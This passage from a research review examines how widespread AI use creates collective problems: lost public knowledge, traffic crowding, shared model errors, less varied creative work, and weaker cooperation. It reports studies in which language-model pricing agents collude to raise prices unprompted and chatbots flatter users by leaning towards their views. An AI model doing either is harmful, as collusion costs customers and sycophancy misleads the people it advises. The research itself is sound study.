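Showing agents their neighbours' checks cut overreliance from 0.49 to zero, while weakening social proof cut it to 0.39. Making verification easier led agents to verify more but did not reduce regret. However, the comparison favours the first intervention because Biswas made visible checking influence agents more than three times as strongly as visible unchecked use. When the intervention was weaker, recovery was only partial. The effort of checking may also matter more than the table suggests. In a separate analysis of hard tasks with a poor AI system, it affected overreliance more than any other factor Biswas varied.

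Biswas's agents are not in a social dilemma as defined here, because each agent's score depends only on its own answers. Agents that stop checking and follow the crowd mainly hurt themselves. The simulation supports the premise that unchecked use can spread by example, but it doesn't test whether people skip checks because others would get the benefit. Where both happen, making checks visible might achieve less than in the simulation, because people could still lose by checking, as the analysts in the handbook example would lose 2 units. Biswas did not fit the model to data and presents the results as hypotheses to test.

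### Question sites after ChatGPT

The best field evidence concerns a related public good, the record people leave when they solve problems in public. On Stack Overflow, programmers ask questions, other programmers answer, and anyone can read the result and vote on it. Someone who asks a chatbot instead may get an answer sooner, but the exchange stays private, so other people can't learn from it and other programmers don't get a chance to correct the answer. This happens even if the person tests the answer carefully, so it isn't the same problem as unchecked use.

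The first careful estimate of this effect is now dated. Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, studied the six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Stack Overflow had been shrinking for years, so they compared it with four sites that ChatGPT should have affected less. They chose the Russian-language Stack Overflow and Segmentfault, a Chinese programming site, because ChatGPT was officially unavailable in Russia and China, and the forums Mathematics and Math Overflow because the free version was then poor at mathematics.

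Relative to those sites, posts on Stack Overflow fell by 15% on average over the six months and by about 25% by the end. In absolute terms, weekly posts fell from around 60,000 to 40,000, and then to 30,000 by May 2024. The researchers did not extend the comparison that far. By then, people in Russia and China could use equally good models, and the models had become much better at mathematics, so the four sites were no longer a fair baseline.

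The missing posts included good ones. The votes that posts received hardly changed, and posts by first-time users fell by only 8%, while posts by people with up to 100 earlier posts fell by more than a fifth.

Later work shows more clearly which questions people stopped asking. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined more than two million questions from 2020 to 2025, using an AI system to grade the difficulty of a sample. The share of basic questions fell from about 33% before ChatGPT to 6.7% three years after its release, while the share of advanced questions rose from 15% to 53.8%. The decline in easier questions was concentrated in topics that Stack Overflow had already covered heavily.

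These are shares of a shrinking total, so they don't show that the number of advanced questions rose. If the total fell by more than about 72%, that number fell too. The shares also don't contradict the earlier finding about votes, because votes measure how well a post was received, not how hard the question was.

In *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production*, Kim, Vitale and colleagues (2026) followed different types of user until November 2023. People who had mainly asked questions began to ask fewer and answer more. Their answers became more similar to ChatGPT's, and askers accepted a smaller share of them. Regular answerers posted fewer answers, but askers accepted a larger share of them. These regular answerers asked as many questions as before, but more of their questions were about new topics.

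Some users may have posted AI-drafted answers without checking them well enough, leaving the askers to find the faults. The study can't confirm this, because similarity to ChatGPT's answers doesn't prove that someone used it, let alone that they failed to check. The study also compared users with their own earlier trends and had no unaffected site as a baseline.

### Visits to Wikipedia

On Wikipedia, the clearest effect is on readers. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, studied AI Overviews, the summaries Google began showing above its search results across the United States in May 2024. They compared search-engine visits to about half a million English articles with visits to the same articles in German, and did the same with French. Google had not yet introduced the summaries by default in the European countries where most readers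 of those editions live.

By the end of 2024, Google's AI summaries had reduced search visits to English Wikipedia articles by 5.45% relative to German and 4.82% relative to French, a loss of about 100 million visits a month. The effect on searches that displayed a summary was probably larger, because only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States and Google showed summaries for only some searches.

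The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, has reported that page views, excluding bots, fell 8% year on year, according to Lacsina's *From clicks to chat*. The foundation partly blames search engines that use AI to answer questions directly, according to Computing's *Wikipedia reports traffic drop, blames AI search and social media*. But the figure only compares one year with the next, so it can't show how much of the fall AI caused.

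There is less evidence of a change in what people write. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan describe an earlier study in which Wikipedia articles that resembled ChatGPT's output lost more readers than other articles. The evidence that editing fell was weaker. *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* estimates the influence of language models on article text at about 1% in certain categories. Some sites may gain contributors. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan also cite a study that found more comments and commenters on Reddit after AI Overviews appeared, possibly because the summaries often link to Reddit.

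### Models of lost skill and knowledge

Several economists have modelled what could happen if people contribute less to shared knowledge for a long time. Acemoglu and two co-authors distinguish general knowledge, such as how shares and bonds work, from knowledge of a particular case, such as how much risk one investor can bear. Good decisions need both. People who work a problem out for themselves learn about their own case and add a little to everyone's general knowledge. An AI system that gives personal advice makes most of that effort unnecessary, so each person decides better today but contributes less to general knowledge.

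In the model, the stock of general knowledge changes like this:

next period's stock = 1 / (Σ² + 1 / (X + N))

X is the current stock of general knowledge, N is the new knowledge that everyone's effort adds, and Σ² is how fast changes in the world make old knowledge obsolete. With Σ² at 0.1 and X at 5, the stock stays constant if N is also 5. If AI advice halves N to 2.5, the stock falls to 4.3 in the next period and eventually to 3.9. In the full model it falls further, because people gain less from effort when general knowledge is scarce, so N shrinks again. This can continue until no general knowledge is left and the AI system's personal advice is useless too. Acemoglu and colleagues call this knowledge collapse.

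They find that more accurate AI advice can raise welfare up to a point and lower it beyond that, while better ways of pooling what people learn always raise welfare. From these findings, the MIT Stone Center, which published a version of the paper, derives a drastic policy of a temporary moratorium on agentic AI followed by a permanent cap on its accuracy.

The prediction of collapse depends on some demanding assumptions, including one about how quickly effort becomes more burdensome as people do more. In the baseline model, general knowledge can vanish completely only if doubling one's effort makes it less than about 2.4 times as burdensome. Otherwise, people put in enough effort to rebuild it when it runs low. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, object that the paper presenting the model never estimates how strongly people cut their effort as AI improves,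 although the result depends on it.

The baseline model also assumes that AI adds nothing to general knowledge, although the economists credit AI with helping scientists design new proteins. When they let AI generate some general knowledge, the worst outcome was no longer a complete loss. In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that the model consists of identical cohorts whose lives never overlap, and argues that including older people alongside younger ones would change the model's main results.

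*Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity* (Battu, 2026) models how people lose the ability to handle unfamiliar problems. People maintain this skill by exploring and making mistakes, and AI can take that practice away. In Battu's illustrative example, the skill collapses if AI use stays above 58% of its maximum. If AI use later returns to zero, people recover the skill without help only if they still have more than about 5% of its maximum level. This result holds only if the skill is harder to rebuild when little of it remains, for instance because mentors have left. Battu also shows that individuals will adopt more AI than is best for society if they undervalue the lost skill. All of this reverses if AI helps people explore, for example by suggesting rival explanations for them to test.

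Meng (2026) addresses unchecked use most explicitly, in *Cognitive Debt*. Cognitive debt is the stock of AI-assisted work that people could not have produced, checked or corrected themselves. It causes no trouble until the AI system fails, and in the meantime people become less worried. Someone who initially estimates the risk of a crisis at 20%, and lowers that estimate by a tenth after each quiet period, will put it at 7% after ten such periods. Meanwhile, the true risk may have risen because fewer people can still catch errors. Meng treats society's ability to check AI-assisted work as a public good and proposes a tax on AI use to protect it. The false sense of security depends on people judging the risk only from how often crises occur, and Meng acknowledges that a quiet period wouldn't necessarily reassure someone who understood how the risk builds up.

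These models produce similar results largely because they are all based on the assumption that AI mostly replaces the effort through which people learn. The similarity is therefore not independent evidence that knowledge or skill will decline.

### A welfare loss or a better source?

A fall in posts or visits is not in itself a loss. Suppose a programmer saves 30 minutes by asking a chatbot instead of posting a question, and the public exchange would have saved 20 later readers 5 minutes each. The group then loses 70 minutes overall. But if those 20 readers can get the same correct answer from a chatbot, the public exchange would have saved them no time, and the group is 30 minutes better off.

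Much of the decline on Stack Overflow looks harmless. According to Han and colleagues, people mostly stopped asking easy questions about well-covered topics, where another exchange adds little to the archive. Experienced users still bring new topics to the site. But del Rio-Chanona and colleagues cite an estimate that duplicates made up only about 3% of posts, and votes on posts did not change, which suggests that useful posts disappeared along with the rest.

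The knowledge may also have moved instead of disappearing. Kallel and El Louadi argue that data from a single site can't show whether people have stopped working problems out or now do so in private chats or company wikis. They add that people may spend the time they save on harder problems and share those results. Even if the work has only moved, the public loses some of the benefit, because outsiders can't read or correct a private chat. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out that the chatbots' owners keep this information, which gives them an advantage over new competitors.

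A reader who gets a correct fact from Wikipedia through a search summary saves a click and loses nothing. But if fewer people visit Wikipedia, fewer may eventually edit it or donate, and its articles would then get worse for all readers and for the AI systems that draw on them. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan measured visits, so their results don't show whether editing, donations or article quality have declined.

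The field evidence shows that people contribute less to a major public question site and visit Wikipedia less from search, but not that they are worse off as a result. Showing a loss would require evidence about how well people solve their problems. For example, researchers could test whether programmers now take longer to fix bugs in software released after the decline began, since the site's older answers can't cover that software.

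## Many people relying on the same or similar systems

When many people follow the same AI advice, the group can do worse even if the advice is accurate and each person has good reason to follow it. Drivers can crowd onto one road, colleagues who rely on one another to catch mistakes can all miss the same ones, writers can produce similar stories, and sellers can stop undercutting one another. Different people lose in each case, and not every case is a social dilemma among the AI's users.

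### Crowding on the roads

Suppose 100 people drive into a town each morning. The highway always takes 30 minutes. The shortcut takes 10 + 0.4x minutes, where x is the number of drivers on it.

| Drivers on the shortcut | Shortcut (minutes) | Highway (minutes) | Average for all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 30 | 30 |
| 25 | 20 | 30 | 27.5 |
| 50 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 100 | 50 | – | 50 |

A navigation app will recommend the shortcut when it is empty, and a single driver who follows this advice saves almost 20 minutes. If the app sends all 100 drivers that way, each trip takes 50 minutes. This isn't a social dilemma, because any driver who ignored the app and took the highway would arrive 20 minutes sooner. The app is giving bad advice because it doesn't account for its own effect on traffic.

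If drivers keep switching to whichever road is faster, they end up with 50 on each. Both roads then take 30 minutes, so the shortcut saves nobody any time. Total travel time is lowest with only 25 drivers on the shortcut. A 26th driver would save 9.6 minutes by taking it, but would slow the other 25 by 0.4 minutes each, or 10 minutes in total. An app that finds each driver the fastest route would still send the 26th driver onto the shortcut, because it ignores the delay to the others.

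If the drivers took turns, each using the shortcut one day in four, they would average 27.5 minutes, but each would be tempted to use it on the other days too. This is closer to snowdrift than to a prisoner's dilemma, because the shortcut is no longer tempting once 50 drivers are on it. A wider shortcut that took 10 + 0.19x minutes would create a social dilemma even by Dawes's narrow definition. It would be faster than the highway even with all 100 drivers on it, so they would all use it every day and take 29 minutes, although they would average just under 25 if they took turns, with half of them using it each day.

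Real navigation services have mixed effects. In *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services*, Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024) simulated the morning rush hour in Florence, Milan and Rome, using GPS records of real trips and the routes suggested by services such as Google Maps and TomTom. In heavy traffic, cars used fewer stretches of road when every driver followed the recommendations than when nobody did: 12–14% fewer in Florence, 10–14% fewer in Rome and 4–7% fewer in Milan.

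The effect of this concentration depended on the city. In Milan, Google Maps and the TomTom services reduced carbon dioxide emissions by 19–22% when everyone used them. In Rome, where the services directed cars onto already busy roads, emissions were lowest when between 20% and 70% of drivers followed the advice, depending on the service. At higher levels of use, four of the six services raised emissions to between 0.5% and 9.1% above the level without navigation. Even a service that chose routes to save fuel became less useful as more drivers adopted it. The simulation probably overstates the problem, because the recommended routes were based on typical traffic and couldn't adjust to the jams they caused.

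Google has since tested a different kind of routing on real roads. *The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026) describes a six-month experiment in ten American cities. On some days, Google Maps steered drivers away from about 100 congested stretches of road in each city if another route took a similar time. This changed the recommendation for fewer than 2% of trips. Speeds rose by about 2% on the targeted roads and 0.35% on all affected roads, including those that took the extra traffic.

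The gain is small, and Google was testing its own product. Still, the experiment shows that an app can improve on ordinary routing without delaying drivers much. It doesn't show whether navigation apps make traffic better or worse overall, because both versions of the app gave directions. In an earlier Google simulation of Salt Lake City, which Cornacchia and colleagues cite, Google's routing shortened travel times by 6.5% on average.

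### Why a better algorithm can lead to worse hiring

Firms that use the same algorithm to screen job applicants can also make worse choices on average than if each used its own judgement, even when the algorithm works normally and is more accurate than that judgement. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed this in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, a study of algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. Critics had mostly worried that such an algorithm could fail everywhere at once or shut the same applicants out of every job.

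In their model, two firms hire one person each, in random order. Each firm hires the highest-ranked applicant on its list who is still available. It can draw up the list itself, independently of the other firm, or use a more accurate list from an algorithm. If both firms use the algorithm, they get the same list.

To see how this can go wrong, suppose there are three applicants, one excellent and two ordinary. A firm's own assessment puts the excellent applicant first 50% of the time, second 30% and last 20%. The algorithm puts that applicant first 60% of the time, second 20% and last 20%. Each firm's chance of hiring the excellent applicant is then:

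| | Other firm makes its own list | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm makes its own list | 41.25% | 38% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 47.5% | 40% |

The two firms face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better using the algorithm whatever the other does, but when both use it, each has a 40% chance, compared with 41.25% if neither does.

The loss comes from the firm that hires second. The algorithm fails to put the excellent applicant first in 40 of 100 rounds. If the second firm uses the same list, it hires that applicant in only 20 of those 40. With its own list, it would do so in 26, because it wouldn't repeat the algorithm's mistake. The two firms together do best when only one of them uses the algorithm.

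The effect is small in this example, and it can be even smaller in Kleinberg and Raghavan's original model. In one case with three firms, the average quality of hires, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from about 0.552 to 0.551 when the firms shared the algorithm. In another case, with two firms, the loss was about 4%. A sufficiently accurate algorithm removes the problem. If the algorithm in the example ranked the excellent applicant first 65% of the time and last only 15%, both firms would gain by sharing it. Kleinberg and Raghavan also found that sharing makes no difference under one standard model of ranking errors. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in a related hiring model and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there.

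Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested these ideas in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They had 20 language models rate real résumés against real job descriptions, then simulated job markets. Among the markets that used language models, firms hired the fewest top applicants when they all used the same randomly chosen model. They did best when each used a recent model from one of several companies. Those models' judgements were more alike than those of randomly selected models, but accuracy affected the firms' results more than variety did.

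The results for applicants were mixed. When 20 firms used randomly chosen models and each interviewed its top quarter of applicants, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. Some of them may have been unsuitable, but only about 0.3% would have got no interviews if the firms had picked people at random. When each firm had one job to fill, however, the applicants who found work got jobs they liked more if all the firms used the same model, because the firms competed for the same people, who could then choose between offers.

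### Different models, same mistakes

AI systems from different companies often make the same mistakes, so buying from several companies may not give a group independent opinions. Kim and colleagues compared 71 models on a multiple-choice test. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors.

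The same is true of more recent models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to judge which of two answers was better. Each was right 91–93% of the time on the main test, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. A standard formula estimates how many independent judges a panel is worth:

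independent judges = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. For these three models ρ was 0.56, so the panel was equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. A panel of six leading models and five weaker ones was equivalent to 3.8, but its majority vote was right less often than that of the three strong models (91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3%).

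A majority vote can even be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 67 models from 21 providers a set of mathematics problems. All 67 failed on the same 5.2% of the problems, more than twice the rate that the correlations between pairs of models would predict. The 5.2% figure is imprecise because it comes from only 17 problems.

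Different AI models also tend to make similar errors when forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. Some correlation is unavoidable because a surprising event makes most forecasters wrong in the same direction, but the errors of human forecasters usually correlate at only 0.1 to 0.3.

Some pairs of models are more independent than others. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used a file-compression program to compare the writing of 38 models and measure how many patterns each pair shared. Pairs that shared fewer patterns tended to make fewer of the same mistakes on separate tests. Someone who needs a second opinion could use such a measure to choose a model, instead of assuming that a different company's model will be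 independent enough.

Shared errors matter most when people rely on one another as a check. Suppose two colleagues review the same contract, and each uses an AI system that misses 10% of the faults. If the systems' errors are unrelated, one fault in 100 gets past both colleagues. If both use the same system and it misses the same faults for each of them, ten in 100 get past both. If the colleagues care only about the final contract, they don't face a social dilemma, because both want to use different systems. But suppose one system misses 10% of faults and the other misses 12%, and their employer rewards each colleague for the faults they find. Both may then choose the more accurate system, even if each would lose more from the faults they miss together than they gain from the reward.

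### Stories that resemble one another

*Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on AI and variety, though it is now dated. In the experiment, 293 people wrote eight-sentence stories. Some wrote without help, some could ask GPT-4 for one idea, and some could ask for up to five. Another 600 people, who didn't know which writers had access to AI, rated the stories for novelty and for usefulness, which included qualities such as whether the story could become a publishable book. Stories by writers who could ask for up to five ideas scored 8.1% higher for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness than stories written without help, and less creative writers gained the most.

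The stories by writers with access to AI were also more like one another. The similarity scores of the unaided stories spanned about 8 points. Access to one AI idea raised a story's similarity to the others in its group by about 11% of that range, and access to five ideas raised it by about 9%. Doshi and Hauser wrote that this resembles a social dilemma, because each writer is better off but together they produce less varied stories.

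The experiment doesn't fully support the comparison to a social dilemma, because it shows that individual writers gain but didn't measure whether anyone loses when stories become more alike. Writers would face a social dilemma if they competed for readers who tire of similar plots, and if they all lost more from the similarity than they gained from better stories. If only readers lose, the loss of variety is an externality for readers rather than a social dilemma among writers.

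Later studies mostly confirm the loss of variety. Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Generative AI and Creativity*, combined 28 studies with 8,214 participants. The ideas people produced with AI were less diverse by 0.86 standard deviations, which researchers usually consider a large effect. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) found AI-generated ideas less diverse than human ones in all 32 comparisons. The effect also occurs outside writing. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a study of 52,000 chess players in which AI feedback improved their play but led them towards similar openings.

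Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, examined how variety changes as more people use the same AI system. Their participants wrote short stories and proposed scientific hypotheses, with AI either finishing a person's draft or providing a draft for the person to finish. Quality rose and variety fell as more people used AI. Variety fell fastest when the researchers assumed that people simply copied the AI system's answer. Their formula is:

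variety = (1 − x)² × H + x² × A + 2x(1 − x) × M

Here x is the share of people who use AI. H is the average difference between two unaided stories, A between two AI-assisted stories, and M between one of each. The formula gives the expected difference between two stories picked at random.

Suppose H and M are both 1 and A is 0.6. Variety falls only from 1 to 0.9 when half of the writers use AI, but to 0.6 when they all do. If M is 1.1 instead, because AI-assisted stories differ from anything people write alone, variety rises slightly at first. Similarly, in the simulated traffic in Italy, the number of roads in use rose by up to 1% at low levels of adoption, and began to fall once between a quarter and half of drivers used the services. A small trial of an AI system may therefore give little warning of what happens when everyone adopts it.

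Nguyen and colleagues found that ideas stayed more varied when people worked through them with the system and when the system drew on a mixture of models and personas. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) extended Doshi and Hauser's experiment by using story plots from ten AI personas. It suggests that the loss of variety may come from giving everyone the same version of a system rather than from AI help itself. In *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* (2024), the mix of genres did not become significantly more uniform when people took part in developing ideas and outlines.

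Variety can also grow over time. *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2025) compared networks made up of people, AI systems or both over repeated rounds of story writing. The AI-only network began with the most diverse stories but became less diverse, while the mixed network ended with the most diverse stories.

### Pricing software and softer competition

When sellers delegate pricing to software, it can benefit them at their customers' expense. Suppose two petrol stations sell 1,000 litres a day between them, and each can add a margin of 10 cents or 6 cents per litre. If both choose 10 cents, they sell 500 litres each and earn €50 each. If only one chooses 6 cents, it sells all 1,000 litres and earns €60. If both choose 6 cents, they earn €30 each. The stations are in a prisoner's dilemma, but it benefits their customers, who pay €40 a day less when both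 stations choose the lower margin.

Software can help the stations escape this dilemma. If each station's program matches a price cut within minutes, undercutting wins few extra customers and soon leaves each station earning €30 instead of €50. So neither has much reason to cut its price, and their customers keep paying the extra €40 a day.

Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu, in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), found evidence that pricing software weakened competition among German petrol stations, where it became widely available in 2017. They couldn't observe which stations used the software, so they inferred it from sudden changes in how stations set prices. Margins rose at stations with local competitors but not at those without. Where just two stations competed, margins rose only if both had adopted the software. This suggests that weaker competition raised margins, since better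 demand forecasts should also have helped stations without rivals.

Pricing programs can reach high prices without anyone designing them to. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) calls this autonomous algorithmic collusion. Earlier experiments used programs that learned by trial and error. These programs often needed long training, and competitors might be able to exploit them. Language models need no such training because a seller can give them instructions in ordinary language.

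Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had language models set prices in simulated markets with a few sellers. The models quickly reached prices and profits above the competitive level, although nobody had told them to collude, partly because they were avoiding price wars. Small and seemingly harmless changes in the wording of their instructions substantially affected how high prices went. A seller could therefore contribute to high prices unintentionally through how it phrased its instructions.

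In the United States, the main legal dispute concerns RealPage, a Texas company whose software landlords use to set rents. Renters sued RealPage and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and operators, alleging that the software enabled landlords to collude to raise rents. A federal court has approved settlements worth nearly $360 million to renters (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). RealPage has also settled with the federal government, but a group of states argue that this doesn't end their own claims (Law360, *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*). In Washington, DC's separate case against RealPage and several landlords, a judge cancelled the March 2027 trial date (Law360, *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*).

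The settlements compensate renters but don't establish whether landlords break the law by sharing rent-setting software. American competition law mainly prohibits agreements between competitors to fix prices. Renters could argue that landlords who used the same company's software had in effect made such an agreement. That argument would be much harder to make against sellers whose separate AI systems arrived at high prices on their own, even if customers paid just as much.

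## AI advice in public-goods games

AI advisers can make people contribute less to a shared pot, but the clearest evidence comes from experiments in which researchers instructed the adviser to argue for selfishness. There is less evidence about ordinary assistants, whose advice raised cooperation in one experiment and had no detectable effect on charitable giving in another.

### Persuasive advisers in a flood game

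In *AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas*, Møller, Galdeman and colleagues (2026) had 1,283 people play a collective-risk dilemma about an imaginary flood, in 307 games of five rounds, normally with five players. Each round, every player received 10 tokens, worth 5 cents each, and decided how many to contribute. Players kept the rest, but if the group contributed less than 6 tokens per player, or 30 in a group of five, there was an 80% chance that they would all lose what they had kept that round.

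The group does better on average by meeting the target than by contributing nothing. If all five players contribute 6 tokens, each keeps 4. If nobody contributes, each has a 20% chance of keeping 10 tokens, which is worth 2 on average. Even a selfish player gains by making up a shortfall of fewer than 8 tokens. But if the other four contribute a total of 30 tokens, the fifth can contribute nothing and keep all 10.

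Players in the control groups made one choice per round. All the others made a provisional choice, then either read a fixed message or chatted with an AI adviser for at least 30 seconds, and then made a final choice. The fixed message recommended high contributions. The cooperative adviser was instructed to persuade players to contribute more, and the selfish adviser to persuade them to contribute less. A personalised version of each adviser chose its arguments based on how the player had answered questions about splitting money with a stranger. For example, the personalised cooperative adviser appealed to duty with players who had given cooperative answers, and described contributions as insurance to those who had given individualistic ones. Everyone in a group had the same kind of adviser.

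| Condition | Average contribution (tokens) | Targets met, out of five | Average bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 6.30 | 3.75 (75%) | $0.68 |
| Fixed message | 6.35 | 3.76 (75%) | $0.70 |
| Cooperative adviser | 6.62 | 4.29 (86%) | $0.72 |
| Cooperative adviser, personalised | 6.57 | 4.20 (84%) | $0.71 |
| Selfish adviser | 5.62 | 2.54 (51%) | $0.54 |
| Selfish adviser, personalised | 5.41 | 2.04 (41%) | $0.49 |

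Each player would have earned a bonus of $1.00 if everyone had contributed exactly 6 tokens in every round, and the average bonus would have been $0.50 if nobody had ever contributed. Players with the personalised selfish adviser contributed more than half of their tokens, but their average bonus was no higher than $0.50.

The cooperative advisers had most of their effect in the first round. The personalised version raised contributions and success the most in that round, followed by the standard version and then the fixed message. These gains later faded, although the advisers kept talking to players every round. Personalisation also made the selfish advisers' effect larger in the first round, and their effect remained significant throughout the game.

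### Why selfish persuasion had larger effects

The selfish advisers typically suggested contributing two or three tokens fewer, while the cooperative advisers suggested one token more. In both cases, average contributions differed from the control groups' by about 0.3 tokens for each token of suggested change. This rough comparison suggests that players may have been no more receptive to selfish arguments than to cooperative ones.

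The target made the drop in contributions more harmful, because control groups of five contributed 31.5 tokens on average, just above the 30 they needed. A small cut by each player was therefore enough to make a group fail, and with the personalised selfish adviser the average fell to 27. The cooperative advisers also had less room to raise the success rate, because control groups already met three quarters of their targets.

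The same features may explain why only the selfish effect lasted. Møller and colleagues found that the results of one round influenced contributions in the next. After a failure, conditional cooperators have a reason to give less, and an adviser's warnings about free riders look more convincing. After a success, extra contributions look wasteful, because tokens above 30 don't benefit the group. One player, whose group had reached 31 the previous round, reasoned that giving 7 tokens instead of 8 might still be enough. But in the 20-token game, every extra token benefits the group, so cooperative persuasion might fade more slowly there.

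The selfish adviser often gave its users bad advice. If the other four players each contribute 6 tokens, a player who follows the adviser's suggestion to contribute 4 makes the group miss its target and can expect to keep only 1.2 tokens. Contributing 6 would let the player keep 4. The adviser had instructions to play down the risk of the flood, so some of the fall in contributions was probably overreliance. An adviser that correctly calculated when free riding would benefit its user would have told many of these players to contribute.

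Among people who gave cooperative answers to the questionnaire, only the selfish advisers changed contributions compared with the control groups, and they lowered them. The personalised selfish adviser told these players that others were exploiting their generosity. Among people who gave individualistic answers, the personalised cooperative adviser, which used an argument about insurance, raised contributions significantly.

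*Algorithmic Advice as a Strategic Signal on Competitive Markets* (2025) examined firms choosing prices and output. Recommendations biased towards collusion raised prices and profits above competitive levels, and the effect was again stronger when firms received individual recommendations instead of a shared one. Unbiased recommendations helped the market settle at competitive outcomes.

### Human and AI advice in three games

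Babin and Chauhan compared human and AI advice in *Chatbot or Humanaut?*, using three games that people played once, for a cent per token:

- In the stag hunt, two players earned 100 tokens each if both took the risky option. The safe option always paid 50, and anyone who took the risk alone got nothing.
- In the public goods game, two players had 100 tokens each. The pot grew by half and the players shared it equally, so each contributed token returned 0.75 to its owner.
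- In the dictator game, one player divided 100 tokens.

*Chatbot or Humanaut?* reports that advice increased the probability of choosing the risky, cooperative option in the stag hunt by 14%, contributions to the public goods game by 19%, and giving in the dictator game by 8%. Both human and AI advice made people more prosocial, but human advice had a larger effect. Earlier players wrote the human advice right after making their own choices.

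People also preferred human advice and were more willing to pay for it. Some players could buy one piece of advice for 5 tokens, two for 9 or three for 12. Human and AI advice cost the same, so these choices show which kind people preferred but not the most they would have paid for either.

The difference in behaviour may come from the content of the advice. The human advice was more specific and appealed more to norms, while the AI advice, from 2024 or earlier, mostly listed considerations. In the stag hunt, the AI advice recommended the safe option to people who disliked risk, which is reasonable for each of them but makes cooperation less likely. In the public goods game, it mentioned the greater good but also told players not to be afraid to defect if they expected the other player to contribute nothing.

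One piece of AI advice wrongly described any outcome in which everybody contributes the same amount as an equilibrium. The only equilibrium for selfish players is for everybody to contribute nothing. The error may have helped the group, because a chatbot that analysed the game more accurately might have given advice less favourable to cooperation.

AI advice might lead to less cooperation than human advice, or than no advice, for three plausible reasons. The AI system might recommend selfish play, people might discount advice from a machine, or the advice might give people an excuse to keep the money. Discounting can only weaken the advice's influence, so it could explain why AI advice raises contributions less than human advice does, but not why contributions would fall below the level people choose without advice. A selfish recommendation or an excuse could explain that drop.

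### What assistants recommend by default

The selfish advisers in the flood game show what an AI system can do when someone instructs it to lower contributions. Whether ordinary assistants also lower contributions depends on what they suggest without such instructions.

In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this with a real donation. Just over 420 people decided how they would divide a £97 lottery prize between themselves and the Against Malaria Foundation if they won it. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. The chatbot's instructions described the decision and required it to stay on topic, but did not favour giving or keeping the money.

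People who consulted the chatbot donated £25.80 on average, compared with £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 without advice. None of these differences was statistically significant, but the experiment doesn't rule out that AI advice moderately reduced giving. The gap between AI advice and no advice has a margin of error of roughly £5.70, so the results are compatible with anything from a fall of about £10 to a rise of about £1.

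If there was a reduction, the amounts the chatbot suggested don't explain it. It named an amount in 64% of conversations, and the average was £36.70, more than people gave unaided. Human advisers who named an amount suggested £35.90 on average. When the researchers put the decision directly to the model, it gave the entire £97 to charity in all 20 trials, but in conversation it moved towards what the user wanted.

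An assistant's own play is a poor guide to its advice. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 234 people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas, with most of the participants facing GPT-5.2. The model opened by cooperating and rarely defected first. That is encouraging for people who play against it, but someone who says they are inclined to defect may not receive equally cooperative advice.

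In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) studied this tendency to agree with users in 30 tasks, including a prisoner's dilemma, a dictator game and a three-player public goods game in which each token returned 0.4 to the player who contributed it. About 1,500 people each completed ten tasks. They said which way they were leaning, and then either decided alone or first discussed the task with GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. The standard chatbot, which the researchers told to act like a typical consumer product, gave 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it.

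Even so, the conversations brought the choices of people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations across all tasks. The effect did not differ significantly between moral and other tasks, or between tasks that involved predicting other people's behaviour and tasks that didn't. A chatbot instructed to be more agreeable narrowed the gap less, but didn't widen it compared with no chat, probably because it still mentioned useful facts and objections that people had overlooked.

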